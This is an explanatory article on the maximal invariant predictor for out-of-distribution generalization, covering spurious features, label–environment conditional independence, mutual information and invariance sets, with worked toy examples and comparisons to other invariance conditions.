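# The maximal invariant predictor: label–environment independence, mutual information and worst-case prediction

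## Background: prediction when the environment changes

In machine learning, the maximal invariant predictor is a predictor for data whose source, or environment, may change after training. It considers only summaries of the input whose relation to the correct answer is the same in every environment, and uses the one that carries the most information about that answer. In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) formulated this as an optimisation problem and asked when its solution also has the lowest possible error in the worst environment. The answer depends a good deal on which environments are considered.

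### Animals on unfamiliar backgrounds

The standard example is an image classifier that fails to recognize a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. For a cow in a pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". They then measured the effect using images from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A classifier trained at ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from nine other locations in the same region.

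Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the cow problem into a benchmark, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. Their standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

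Newer image models still have this weakness. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, trained a linear classifier on the features of CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with captions. When 95% of the training birds were on the expected background, the classifier's accuracy was 79.8% on average and 61.6% in the worst group. When all of them were, worst-group accuracy fell to 24.5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

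A drop like this does not by itself show that a model relies on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that accuracy on unusual backgrounds mixes reliance on the background with ordinary confusion between similar classes. Controlled background swaps give more direct evidence. In tests of three image encoders, *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points when an object was moved onto another background typical of its own class, and by 17 to 19 points when the background came from a randomly chosen class. The difference of about 11 or 12 points therefore comes from what the background depicts and not from the cutting and pasting. The background also affects confidence. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) let three such models decline to answer when the gap between their two top scores was small. On Waterbirds, the answer rate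 for the group with the fewest answers was 13 to 22 points below the overall rate.

This particular fault has good repairs. Zaazou and Thomas, for example, cut out the animals, paste each onto many random backgrounds and train the encoder to give all the copies the same features. This raises worst-group accuracy to about 92%, even when every bird in the training data appears on its usual background. But their method relies on knowing beforehand that the background is the nuisance. The maximal invariant predictor is for cases where the nuisance is unknown and the only clue is that the data come from several places.

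### Environment, representation, spurious feature

X is the input (the photograph), Y is the label (the animal in it), and E is the environment, the condition under which someone collects the data, such as a camera location, a country or a hospital scanner. Each environment has its own joint distribution of X and Y. Koyama and Yamaguchi treat E as a random variable, which may combine weather, lighting and anything else that affects the pictures.

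A representation Φ is any function of the input. It may keep some measured variables and drop the rest, or it may be the output of a layer in a neural network. The outline of the animal and the colour of the ground are both representations of the photograph.

A feature is spurious when its relation to the label changes between environments. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine cow photographs from two countries, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. Grass predicts cows well in both countries, but it is spurious because the strength of the link differs. The method relies on such differences to detect spurious features.

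### The worst-case goal

Let f be a predictor and ℓ a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The risk of f in environment e is its expected loss there:

Rₑ(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) | E = e ]

(E before a square bracket is the usual sign for an expected value; E alone always means the environment.) The goal is to find the f that achieves

min over f of max over e of Rₑ(f).

The inner maximum is the worst-case risk of f. A predictor is worst-case optimal if no other predictor has a lower one.

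The maximum is taken over every environment in which the predictor may have to work, including those that supplied no training data, so someone must specify that set. Koyama and Yamaguchi give two extreme examples using animal photographs. If every picture comes from the animal's natural habitat, the background is useful evidence and a predictor that ignores it is not optimal. If the environments include total darkness, every picture taken there is black and no reasonable solution exists.

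Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, concedes that a single very noisy environment can dominate the maximum, so that two predictors tie even though one is clearly worse in the easy environments. An average over likely environments would avoid this, but it requires a probability for each possible environment, which people can seldom specify. He keeps the maximum as the simplest measure that captures the problem.

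### Why a low average loss is not enough

The usual way to train a predictor is to pool all the data and minimise the average loss. Arjovsky and colleagues designed a test, Colored MNIST, to make this method fail. They label images of handwritten digits 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flip a quarter of the labels at random, so that the shape of the digit gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. They also colour each image red or green, so that the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

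In the pooled training data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, so minimising average loss favours colour. The network used colour and reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the test environment. More training data would not have helped, because colour is the better predictor in the pooled data.

Minimising the worst training loss instead of the average doesn't help either. Colour is right at least 80% of the time in both training environments, so it still predicts better than shape. Arjovsky proves more generally that, under standard regularity conditions, a predictor that minimises the worst training loss is also a stationary point of some weighted sum of the training losses. The method therefore amounts to pooling with different weights.

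The cow example differs slightly from Colored MNIST. The animal's shape identifies it perfectly and the grass only nine times in ten, so, as Arjovsky notes, pooled training with unlimited data would produce a model that relies on the shape. The problem arises from limited data and very flexible models. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues fits this description, since it classified every group of training images perfectly but failed on new ones. The maximal invariant predictor is defined in terms of true distributions, so it addresses the Colored MNIST problem but does not directly address a shortage of images of waterbirds on land.

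### Conditional independence

In Colored MNIST, an image of a 7 has label 1 with probability 0.75 in all three environments, so knowing which environment it came from would not change a prediction based on the digit. But if the two labels are equally common, a red image judged by colour alone has label 1 with probability 0.8, 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the environment.

The label is conditionally independent of the environment given Φ when the environment adds nothing to the odds once Φ is known:

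P(Y = y | Φ = φ, E = e) = P(Y = y | Φ = φ)

for every label y and every pair φ, e that can occur together. The short notation is Y ⊥ E | Φ. Shape satisfies it and colour does not.

A representation can satisfy the condition without being useful for prediction. For example, if each label has the same frequency in every environment, a representation that discards the entire image satisfies the condition but contains no information about the label. Choosing among the representations that satisfy it therefore requires a measure of how much information each one contains about the label.

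### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label with probabilities P(y) it is

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

in bits. A fair binary label has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that never varies has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|Φ) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after one has seen Φ: compute the entropy of Y separately for each value of Φ, then average, weighting each value by its probability. Mutual information is the difference,

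I(Y;Φ) = H(Y) − H(Y|Φ).

Take a fair binary label and a binary feature that matches it 90% of the time. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, describes the same arrangement as a noisy disk drive that now and then flips a bit. Whichever value the feature takes, the label agrees with it with probability 0.9, so

H(Y|Φ) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

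The feature provides 0.531 bits of information about the label, leaving 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The digit's shape, which matches the label 75% of the time, provides only 0.189 bits.

A feature that matches the label 10% of the time, as colour does in the Colored MNIST test environment, also supplies 0.531 bits, because anyone who knows that the feature is usually wrong can predict the opposite label and be right 90% of the time. Mutual information within one environment therefore doesn't show whether a relation has reversed in another, and the independence condition is needed for that.

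### The prediction E[Y|Φ]

The conditional expectation E[Y|Φ] turns a representation Φ into a prediction. For each value of Φ, it is the average of Y over all cases with that value. When Y is 0 or 1, this average is the probability that Y = 1. With the 90% feature, E[Y|Φ] is 0.9 when the feature is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0. For a label with more than two categories, Y can be coded as a list with a one in the true category's position and zeros elsewhere, and E[Y|Φ] is then the list of category probabilities.

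No other function of Φ has a lower expected squared loss. Write m(Φ) for E[Y|Φ] and let g(Φ) be any rival. Then

E[(Y − g(Φ))²] = E[(Y − m(Φ))²] + E[(m(Φ) − g(Φ))²].

The cross term vanishes because Y − m(Φ) averages to zero for each value of Φ. The last term is never negative, so the rival predictor can at best match m(Φ).

The same holds for log loss, which is −log₂ p bits when the forecast assigns probability p to the true label. The expected log loss of any forecast based on Φ equals H(Y|Φ) plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true conditional probabilities and the forecast ones. This divergence is zero only when the two agree. The best achievable log loss is therefore H(Y|Φ), or H(Y) − I(Y;Φ), so each extra bit of mutual information lowers it by one bit.

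All of this holds for one fixed distribution. Colored MNIST shows what happens when the distribution changes. The table gives the expected log loss in bits of three forecasts, assuming both labels are equally common. One predicts from colour using the pooled training probability of 85%, one predicts from shape using 75%, and one always gives even odds.

| Forecast from | Colour matches 80% (training) | Colour matches 90% (training) | Colour matches 10% (test) | Worst case |
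|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.735 | 0.485 | 2.487 | 2.487 |
| Shape | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Colour wins in both training environments. In the test environment it does far worse than no information at all.

### Where the idea came from

The search for stable relations began in causal inference, where the distinction between causes and effects explains why some relations last. Arjovsky has a compact example. A variable X1 influences Y, and Y influences X2:

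Y = X1 + noise, X2 = βY + noise,

where X1 and both noises have variance 1 and β differs between environments. At β = 10, predicting Y from its effect X2 leaves a mean squared error of about 0.01, against 1 for a prediction from its cause X1. Carry both rules to an environment with β = −200. The error of the rule based on X2 jumps to about 870, and the error of the rule based on X1 is still 1.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that the distribution of a variable given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes anywhere in the system except on the variable itself. The distribution given only some of the direct causes may change. Haavelmo had discussed this in 1944 under the name of autonomy. The paper added a way to infer causes from invariance. Its method tests sets of variables for invariance across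 environments, and the variables common to every set that passes are, with a controlled probability of error, causes of the target.

Gene-knockout experiments provide an example. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more when experimenters had disabled other genes than when they had left the cells alone, so its distribution was not invariant. An analysis that accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, detected no significant difference between the two conditions.

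Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, apply the idea to prediction. They predict Y with its conditional mean given an invariant subset of variables, and prove that this predictor has the lowest worst-case squared error over a broad class of environments that share the conditional distribution of Y given that subset. They stress that a new environment is only assumed to share this distribution, and no amount of training data can test that assumption.

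Selecting a subset of the variables works better for genes than for photographs, where the variables are pixels and no fixed set of pixels corresponds to an object such as a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore learn a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Their method, invariant risk minimisation, constrains only the conditional expectation E[Y|Φ] when the loss is squared loss or log loss. Koyama and Yamaguchi also learn a representation, but they require the label and environment to be fully independent given the representation, and they use mutual information to choose among the representations that satisfy this condition.

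## The invariance set: representations that make the label independent of the environment

Koyama and Yamaguchi collect every representation that meets this independence requirement into one set:

The invariance set 𝓘 consists of all functions Φ of X such that P(Y | Φ, E = e) = P(Y | Φ) for every environment e.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, call this set of representations the invariance set. They write the condition as Y ⊥ E | Φ, and also as the entropy equality H(Y|Φ) = H(Y|Φ,E).

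Whether a representation belongs to the invariance set depends on which environments are specified. A representation may belong to it for two hospitals but not after a third is added.

### Four equivalent conditions

The conditional mutual information

I(Y;E|Φ) = H(Y|Φ) − H(Y|Φ,E)

is the number of bits that the environment still provides about the label once Φ is known. Suppose that Y, Φ and E take finitely many values and that every environment has positive probability. Then these conditions are equivalent:

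- Y ⊥ E | Φ.
- P(Y | Φ = φ, E = e) is the same for every environment e in which the value φ occurs.
- H(Y|Φ) = H(Y|Φ,E).
- I(Y;E|Φ) = 0.

The proof uses the definition of conditional independence, P(y,e|φ) = P(y|φ) P(e|φ). If φ occurs in environment e, then P(e|φ) is positive, and dividing by it gives P(y|φ,e) = P(y|φ). The right-hand side does not depend on e, so P(y|φ,e) is the same in every environment where φ occurs.

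Conversely, suppose they agree, and write c(y,φ) for their common value. The pooled probability is a weighted average over environments,

P(y|φ) = Σₑ P(e|φ) P(y|φ,e) = c(y,φ),

so P(y|φ,e) = P(y|φ). Multiplying by P(e|φ) gives back the independence condition.

The two information conditions are the same statement, by the definition of I(Y;E|Φ). To connect them with the other two, write out the difference between the entropies and group the terms by φ and e:

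I(Y;E|Φ) = Σ P(φ,e) · KL( P(Y|φ,e) ‖ P(Y|φ) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. No divergence is negative, so the sum is zero exactly when all of them are, which means that P(Y|φ,e) = P(Y|φ) for every φ and e that occur together. ∎

### Qualifications

Treating E as a random variable means giving each environment a probability. If there are finitely many environments and all the probabilities are positive, their values affect the size of I(Y;E|Φ) but not whether it is zero. Constantinou and Dawid (2015), in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*, treat the environment as an index without probabilities and prove that the usual rules of conditional independence still hold for a random variable such as Y when the set of environments is discrete.

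An environment with zero weight drops out of the sum, so its label distribution could be anything. When E is continuous, like temperature or brightness, every single value has probability zero. Koyama and Yamaguchi's definition requires stability in all environments, but the information conditions guarantee it only in almost all of them, and a single exception could still determine the worst-case risk.

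Values of Φ that occur in only one environment satisfy the condition automatically, because there is no other environment to compare them with. In the extreme case, Φ identifies the environment, as when every camera stamps its location on its photographs. Knowing E then adds no information beyond Φ, so I(Y;E|Φ) is zero however much the relation between picture and label changes from camera to camera.

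This happens in a toy example by Liu and colleagues, where photographs of cats and dogs have a background (water or grass) and a photographer's signature (Irma or Eric). In one environment, 90% of the cats are by water with Irma's signature and 10% are on grass with Eric's, and the proportions are reversed for dogs. In the other environment, the signatures are swapped. If cats and dogs are equally common, a photograph signed by Irma shows a cat with probability 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, so the signature alone fails the invariance condition. Background and signature together pass, but only because each combination occurs in just one of the two environments, so they would pass whatever the proportions were.

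Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, therefore proves a similar equivalence under the assumption that the same feature values can occur in every environment. Poor overlap also causes problems in practice. Patel simulated data from strongly differing environments and applied a standard conditional independence test that has to estimate the environment from the features. The test rejected the direct causes of Y in all 150 data sets with a linear mechanism, even though they belonged to the invariance set by construction and the test's nominal error rate was 5%.

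For continuous Y, differential entropy −∫ p(y) log₂ p(y) dy replaces entropy. It can be negative, which is harmless, but it can also be infinite, and the difference between two infinite entropies is undefined. The average divergence in the formula above is still meaningful in that case, so it is the safer definition of I(Y;E|Φ).

The earlier linear example, with Y = X1 + noise and X2 = βY + noise, has a continuous label. Koyama and Yamaguchi use it with β as the environment E and with normal distributions for X1 and both noises. Given X1, the label is then normal with mean X1 and variance 1 in every environment. Its conditional entropy is ½ log₂(2πe) ≈ 2.05 bits (where e is the constant 2.718…), whether or not one knows E, so X1 belongs to the invariance set. X2 does not, because the best estimate of Y from X2 is ⅔·X2 when E = 1 and −⅔·X2 when E = −1. The remaining uncertainty is about 1.75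 bits in both environments, so comparing their conditional entropies would miss this reversal. The test has to compare a forecaster who knows the environment with one who does not.

### The two-feature example

In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) look for the part of a text that justifies a prediction. In one task, the texts are beer reviews and the label Y is whether the reviewer rated the smell positively. The sentence about the smell, X1, influences the label, which in turn influences the reviewer's overall verdict, X2. Both X1 and X2 predict the label well, but only X1 explains it.

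They reduce this to a toy model with binary variables. Leaving out a third feature, it has the following parts:

- Y equals X1 with probability 0.9 in every environment.
- X2 equals Y with probability q, independently of X1 once Y is known.
- P(X1 = 1) and q may change between environments.

Chang and colleagues use two environments. In e1, P(X1 = 1) = 0.5 and q = 0.9. In e2, P(X1 = 1) = 0.6 and q is still 0.9. A useful addition is an environment e3 with P(X1 = 1) = 0.5 and q = 0.1, in which the verdict usually contradicts the label.

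X1 passes by construction. X2 alone fails, even between e1 and e2, where its own reliability does not change. The reason is that the label becomes more common. In e2, P(Y = 1) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 | X2 = 1) = (0.58 × 0.9) / (0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1) ≈ 0.926,

P(Y = 0 | X2 = 0) = (0.42 × 0.9) / (0.42 × 0.9 + 0.58 × 0.1) ≈ 0.867.

Both probabilities are 0.9 in e1. Chang and colleagues conclude that the invariance condition screens out X2.

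It does exclude X2 alone, but the pair (X1, X2) passes in these two environments. If X1 = 1, the odds that Y = 1 are 9 to 1. Seeing X2 = 1 as well multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives 81 to 1, or a probability of 81/82 ≈ 0.988. If X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, the two observations cancel and the probability is 0.5. The cases with X1 = 0 mirror these. The calculation doesn't use P(X1 = 1), the only thing that differs between e1 and e2.

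According to *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026), an invariant set of variables can include effects of the label, as long as no environment interferes with the mechanisms that produce those effects. Environment e3 interferes with the mechanism that produces X2. Seeing X2 = 1 now divides the odds that Y = 1 by 9, so when both features are 1 the probability that Y = 1 is 0.5 instead of 0.988. The pair (X1, X2) is therefore no longer in the invariance set, but X1 alone still is.

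The table gives one of the compared probabilities for each representation, followed by the conditional mutual information with all environments weighted equally.

| Representation | Probability compared | e1 | e2 | e3 | Bits from E, using e1 and e2 | Bits from E, using all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Y = 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.0047 | 0.0041 |
| X1 | Y = 1 given X1 = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
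| X2 | Y = 1 given X2 = 1 | 0.9 | 0.926 | 0.1 | 0.0017 | 0.480 |
| X1 and X2 | Y = 1 given both are 1 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.192 |

With e1 and e2 alone, X2 is outside the invariance set by only 0.0017 bits. It is still excluded because the definition allows no tolerance, but a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level would need roughly 4,000 reviews to detect the difference with 80% power.

### All fifteen representations

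The two-feature example is small enough that we can list its whole invariance set. Patel proves that renaming a representation's values one for one doesn't affect whether it belongs to the set, so membership depends only on which inputs the representation groups together. The four possible inputs (11, 10, 01 and 00, with X1 written first) can be grouped in fifteen ways. A grouping belongs to the set if, within each group, P(Y = 1) is the same in every environment.

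With e1 alone, all fifteen pass, since there is nothing to compare. With e1 and e2, five pass:

- the pair (X1, X2), which keeps all four inputs apart;
- X1;
- the sum X1 + X2, which merges 10 and 01;
- X1, together with X2 only when X1 = 1;
- X1, together with X2 only when X1 = 0.

Three of these are not subsets of the variables, so a method that selects variables could not return them. With all three environments, only X1 is left.

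With e1 and e3 but not e2, the result changes and three representations pass: X1, the constant, and a feature that records whether X1 and X2 agree. The last one passes because it doesn't help predict the label by itself. In both environments, the label is 1 half the time whether or not X1 and X2 agree.

### Functions of a member

A function of a representation in the invariance set need not be in the set, so discarding information does not guarantee invariance. With e1 and e2, the pair belongs to the set, but X2 and the constant do not, even though both are functions of the pair. The constant belongs only if P(Y) is the same in every environment, as both Patel and *GRIT* (2025) note.

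To see what goes wrong, let Φ be a member and g(Φ) a function of it that merges some values. Then

P(Y | g(Φ) = γ, e) = Σ P(Y | φ) · P(φ | γ, e),

where the sum runs over the values φ that g maps to γ. The label probabilities P(Y|φ) are stable, but their weights can shift. The group X2 = 1, for example, consists of input 11, with probability 0.988, and input 01, with probability 0.5. Input 11 makes up 82% of the group in e1 and 87% in e2, which moves the average from 0.9 to 0.926.

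The formula also gives two conditions under which merging is safe. One is that all the merged values have the same label probabilities, so their weights don't matter. For example, X1 + X2 passes with e1 and e2 because the inputs 10 and 01 both give Y = 1 with probability 0.5. For the same reason, the prediction P(Y|Φ) made from any member Φ of the invariance set is also a member. If the prediction is 0.7 for some group of cases, 70% of them have Y = 1 in every environment.

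The other condition is that the weights within each group stay the same in every environment. X1 meets it because, among inputs with X1 = 1, 82% also have X2 = 1 in both e1 and e2. The condition is sufficient by the contraction rule in Constantinou and Dawid's calculus: if E is independent of Φ given g(Φ), and independent of Y given Φ, then E is independent of Φ and Y jointly given g(Φ).

An important special case is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes between environments but P(Y|X) does not, so the whole input X is a member of the invariance set. Environments e1 and e2 are an example. X2 alone is not a member for these environments, because P(Y|X2) differs between them even though P(Y|X) does not.

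### Adding features

Adding a feature to a representation can bring it into the invariance set or remove it. With e1 and e2, X2 alone is not in the set, but X1 and X2 together are. With all three environments, the constant is not in the set, X1 is, and the pair is not. A search that added one variable at a time and stopped at the first failure could therefore miss the right subset, so Patel's search procedure tests subsets of variables one by one in order of size.

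Mutual information shows how much damage a new feature W does. Expanding I(Y;(E,W)|Φ) in two orders gives

I(Y;E|Φ,W) = I(Y;E|Φ) + I(Y;W|Φ,E) − I(Y;W|Φ).

If Φ is a member, the first term on the right is zero. The enlarged representation is then a member exactly when W provides as many bits to a forecaster who knows the environment as to one who does not. With all three environments in the two-feature example, X2 adds 0.211 bits to X1 for a forecaster who knows which environment a review came from, and 0.019 bits for one who does not. The difference is the 0.192 bits in the table.

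Adding a feature to a member of the invariance set therefore always gives another member if, given the original member, the feature is irrelevant to the label in every environment. In the cat and dog example, the animal feature determines the label, so any feature can be added to it. Liu and colleagues describe the invariance set for their full collection of six environments as the functions of the animal feature, but by their definition it also contains the animal together with the signature, and even the entire photograph. In the example as written, invariance alone does not exclude the background from the representation, although a predictor would still be wrong to use the background if the animal feature were sometimes unclear.

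Combining two members of the set can also produce a representation outside it. With e1 and e3, both X1 and the agreement feature belong to the set. Together they determine X2, so combining them is equivalent to using the pair (X1, X2), which does not belong. The set may therefore have no single member that contains all the others.

### Subsets of variables and causes

For subsets of variables, causal assumptions make the invariance set much easier to describe. Patel assumes that the data come from a causal graph and that no environment interferes with the mechanism that produces Y from its direct causes. Patel also assumes that the environments vary enough that a subset's relation to Y changes in some environment if the subset includes a direct or indirect effect of Y or omits a direct cause. Under these conditions, the invariant subsets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes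 of Y and none of its effects.

The conditions nearly restate the conclusion, as Patel partly acknowledges by describing them as distinctions that the environments must reveal. They are useful because they separate two ways that environments can be inadequate, and the two-feature example illustrates both. With only e1 and e2, nothing disturbs the verdict X2, so a subset containing an effect is invariant. With only e1 and e3, nothing changes the frequency of X1, so the empty subset is invariant although it omits a cause. All three environments together satisfy both conditions, and {X1} is the only invariant subset.

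If another variable were neither a cause nor an effect of the label, adding it to X1 would give another invariant subset. Patel simulated eight models with eight variables, three direct causes and samples of 2,000. The test accepted 92% of the subsets that consisted of the three causes and one such variable. It accepted the full set of causes every time and rejected every set made up of only some of them. In one model, however, it wrongly accepted another set with fewer than three variables. The percentages are rough because there were so few models, but they broadly fit the theorem.

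### Adding environments

Adding environments can shrink the invariance set but never enlarge it. If P(Y|Φ) is the same across a collection of environments, it is the same across any subset of them. The invariance set for all environments is therefore contained in the set for the training environments. Liu and colleagues identify the difference between these two sets as the main difficulty in learning an invariant predictor from data.

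Adding a copy of an old environment removes nothing from the invariance set. Peters and colleagues point out that if all environments are identical, invariance cannot distinguish causes from other variables. Adding a mixture of old environments also removes nothing. For example, if P(Y|Φ) is 0.9 in each of two hospitals, it is 0.9 in any pool of their patients.

Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim in their Theorem 2.3. Let Φ̂ be the most informative member of the invariance set for some collection of environments. The theorem states that adding an environment in which P(Y|Φ̂) is unchanged leaves the invariance set the same. The two-feature example contradicts this. With e1 alone, every representation is a member and the pair (X1, X2) is the most informative. The label probabilities given the pair are the same in e2, so the theorem applies. Yet adding e2 removes ten of the fifteen representations,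 including X2 and the constant. The published one-sentence proof assumes that the new environment cannot exclude any representation, which is what it needs to show. The premise guarantees only that Φ̂ itself remains in the set.

The error affects how one should judge a collection of environments, because what matters is which members they remove from the invariance set, and the set's size does not show that. Liu and colleagues treat a smaller set as a sign of more useful variation, and aim to divide data into environments that make it as small as possible. But e2 cuts the set from fifteen members to five without removing the pair, the member that relies on the unstable verdict. Adding e3 to e1 removes twelve of the fifteen, only two more than e2 removes, and the pair is among them.

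With enough environments, the invariance set can be empty. Suppose that every photograph in two of the environments is black because the scene is dark. In one, 30% of the animals are cows, and in the other, 60% are. Any function of the input gives the same value for every black photograph, and given that value, the probability of a cow is 0.3 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. So no representation, not even a constant, makes the label independent of the environment. Koyama and Yamaguchi exclude such cases by assuming that the invariance set is not empty.

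## How this condition differs from other kinds of invariance

Researchers apply the word "invariant" to several conditions that are easy to confuse. A representation belongs to the invariance set when Y ⊥ E | Φ, so that P(Y|Φ) is the same in every environment. For brevity, call this the label condition. Four other conditions have a similar purpose:

- Marginal matching, Φ ⊥ E: Φ has the same distribution in every environment.
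- Class-conditional matching, Φ ⊥ E | Y: among cases with the same label, Φ has the same distribution in every environment.
- Mean invariance: E[Y|Φ] is the same in every environment.
- Calibration in every environment: among cases with a forecast of 70%, the label is 1 in 70% of them, wherever they come from.

For a binary label, mean invariance and calibration nearly coincide with the label condition. The two matching conditions can contradict it. The table applies these conditions to environments e1 and e2 of the two-feature example, where X1 = 1 becomes more common but no mechanism changes. Where a condition fails, the table gives a probability that differs between e1 and e2.

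| Representation | Marginal matching | Class-conditional matching | Label condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | holds | holds | fails (0.5, 0.58) |
| X1 | fails (0.5, 0.6) | fails (0.9, 0.931) | holds |
| X2 | fails (0.5, 0.564) | holds | fails (0.9, 0.926) |
| X1 and X2 | fails (0.41, 0.492) | fails (0.81, 0.838) | holds |
| Whether X1 and X2 agree | holds | fails (0.82, 0.845) | fails (0.5, 0.598) |

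### Marginal matching

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained a network on labelled data from one environment and unlabelled data from another. They wanted features that predict the label but not which environment an input came from. The training is adversarial because a second classifier learns to identify the environment from the features, while the network learns features that make this classifier fail. This approach has the advantage of needing no labels from the new environment, whereas checking the label condition requires them.

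In the two-feature example, marginal matching excludes X1 because P(X1 = 1) rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Of the fifteen possible representations, only the constant and the agreement feature have the same distribution in e1 and e2. Neither satisfies the label condition, so no representation satisfies both conditions.

Marginal matching can also accept a feature whose relationship to the label reverses between environments. X2 matches the label 90% of the time in e1 and 10% of the time in e3, but it still satisfies marginal matching because it equals 1 half the time in both.

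Another problem arises when label 1 is more common in one environment than in the other. A classifier that uses matched features must predict label 1 equally often in both. Its error rate in each environment is at least the gap between how often it predicts label 1 and how often label 1 occurs, so the two error rates add up to at least the difference between the label frequencies. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which label 1 has frequency 0.5 in the source environment and 0.9 in the target. A classifier that is perfect in the source can then be at most 60% accurate in the target, not 20% as they write. Ordinary training on the source data would have done better in their example, because the resulting classifier also works in the target.

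*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a looser bound that also covers imperfect matching. The bound grows as the label distributions move apart and as the feature distributions move closer together. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that match the features and minimise source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

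Koyama and Yamaguchi built a version of Colored MNIST in which marginal matching selects the wrong feature even though the digits are equally common in every environment. They add a blue channel to each image and vary how often it is on between environments. When it is off, the digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time, and when it is on, only 25%. The shape has the same distribution in every environment, but its relationship to the label depends on how often the blue channel is on. Shape and blue channel together satisfy the label condition but fail marginal matching. A predictor that uses only the shape is right 25% of the time in the worst environment, compared with 75% for one that uses both.

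### Class-conditional matching

If differing label frequencies are the problem, an obvious remedy is to match the features separately within each label, as the 2020 paper on generalized label shift proposes. X1 does not meet this condition either. Among cases with Y = 1, the share with X1 = 1 is 0.9 in e1 and 0.54/0.58 ≈ 0.931 in e2. X2 meets it because it equals the label with probability 0.9 in both environments.

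Class-conditional matching requires the probability of Φ given Y to be the same in every environment, while the label condition requires this of the probability of Y given Φ. Suppose that Y is a disease and Φ a symptom. When the disease becomes more common, the share of people with the disease who have the symptom may stay the same, but the chance that someone with the symptom has the disease goes up.

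The two can hold together only if the label frequencies are stable. Suppose both hold, and every value of Φ can occur with every label in each environment. The joint probability of φ and y in environment e then has two expressions:

P(φ|e) P(y|φ) = P(φ|y) P(y|e).

So P(φ|e) is P(y|e) times a factor that does not depend on e. Summing P(φ|e) over φ gives 1, so P(y|e) must be the same in every environment.

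When the label frequencies are stable, class-conditional matching implies the label condition by Bayes' rule. The converse does not hold. Between e1 and e3, for example, the agreement feature satisfies the label condition, but the share of Y = 1 cases in which X1 and X2 agree falls from 82% to 18%.

Arjovsky and colleagues note that class-conditional matching could in principle solve the original Colored MNIST, where neither the digits nor the label frequencies change across environments. They then consider a problem with a noisy binary label where only P(X) varies across environments, so the whole input satisfies the label condition. For almost every pair of input distributions, however, class-conditional matching rules out every representation except a constant.

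*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) overlooks the role of label frequencies when it states that an effect of the label satisfies the label condition as long as the environment does not act on it. X2 is a counterexample between e1 and e2. The paper's theorem about models in which every feature is an effect of the label is unaffected, because it holds P(Y) fixed.

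### Mean invariance

Invariant risk minimisation requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove that, under squared or logistic loss, such a classifier exists exactly when E[Y|Φ] is the same across all environments that share a given value of Φ.

The equivalence holds only if the classifier can take any form. If classifiers must be linear with no constant term, a representation that is always 0 passes even when the average label differs between environments, because every such classifier then predicts 0 and all of them are equally good.

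Mean invariance is weaker than the label condition when the label is a number. To adapt an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, let Y = X1 + noise, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and let X1 have the same distribution in both. The mean is invariant because E[Y|X1] = X1 in both environments. But the distribution of Y given X1 differs between them, and I(Y;E|X1) is about 0.04 bits when the environments have equal weight.

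Whether that matters depends on how the prediction is used. The best point forecast under squared loss is X1 in both environments, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise to vary. Statements about uncertainty carry over less well, since the interval X1 ± 6.2 contains the label 95% of the time in the first environment but 83% in the second.

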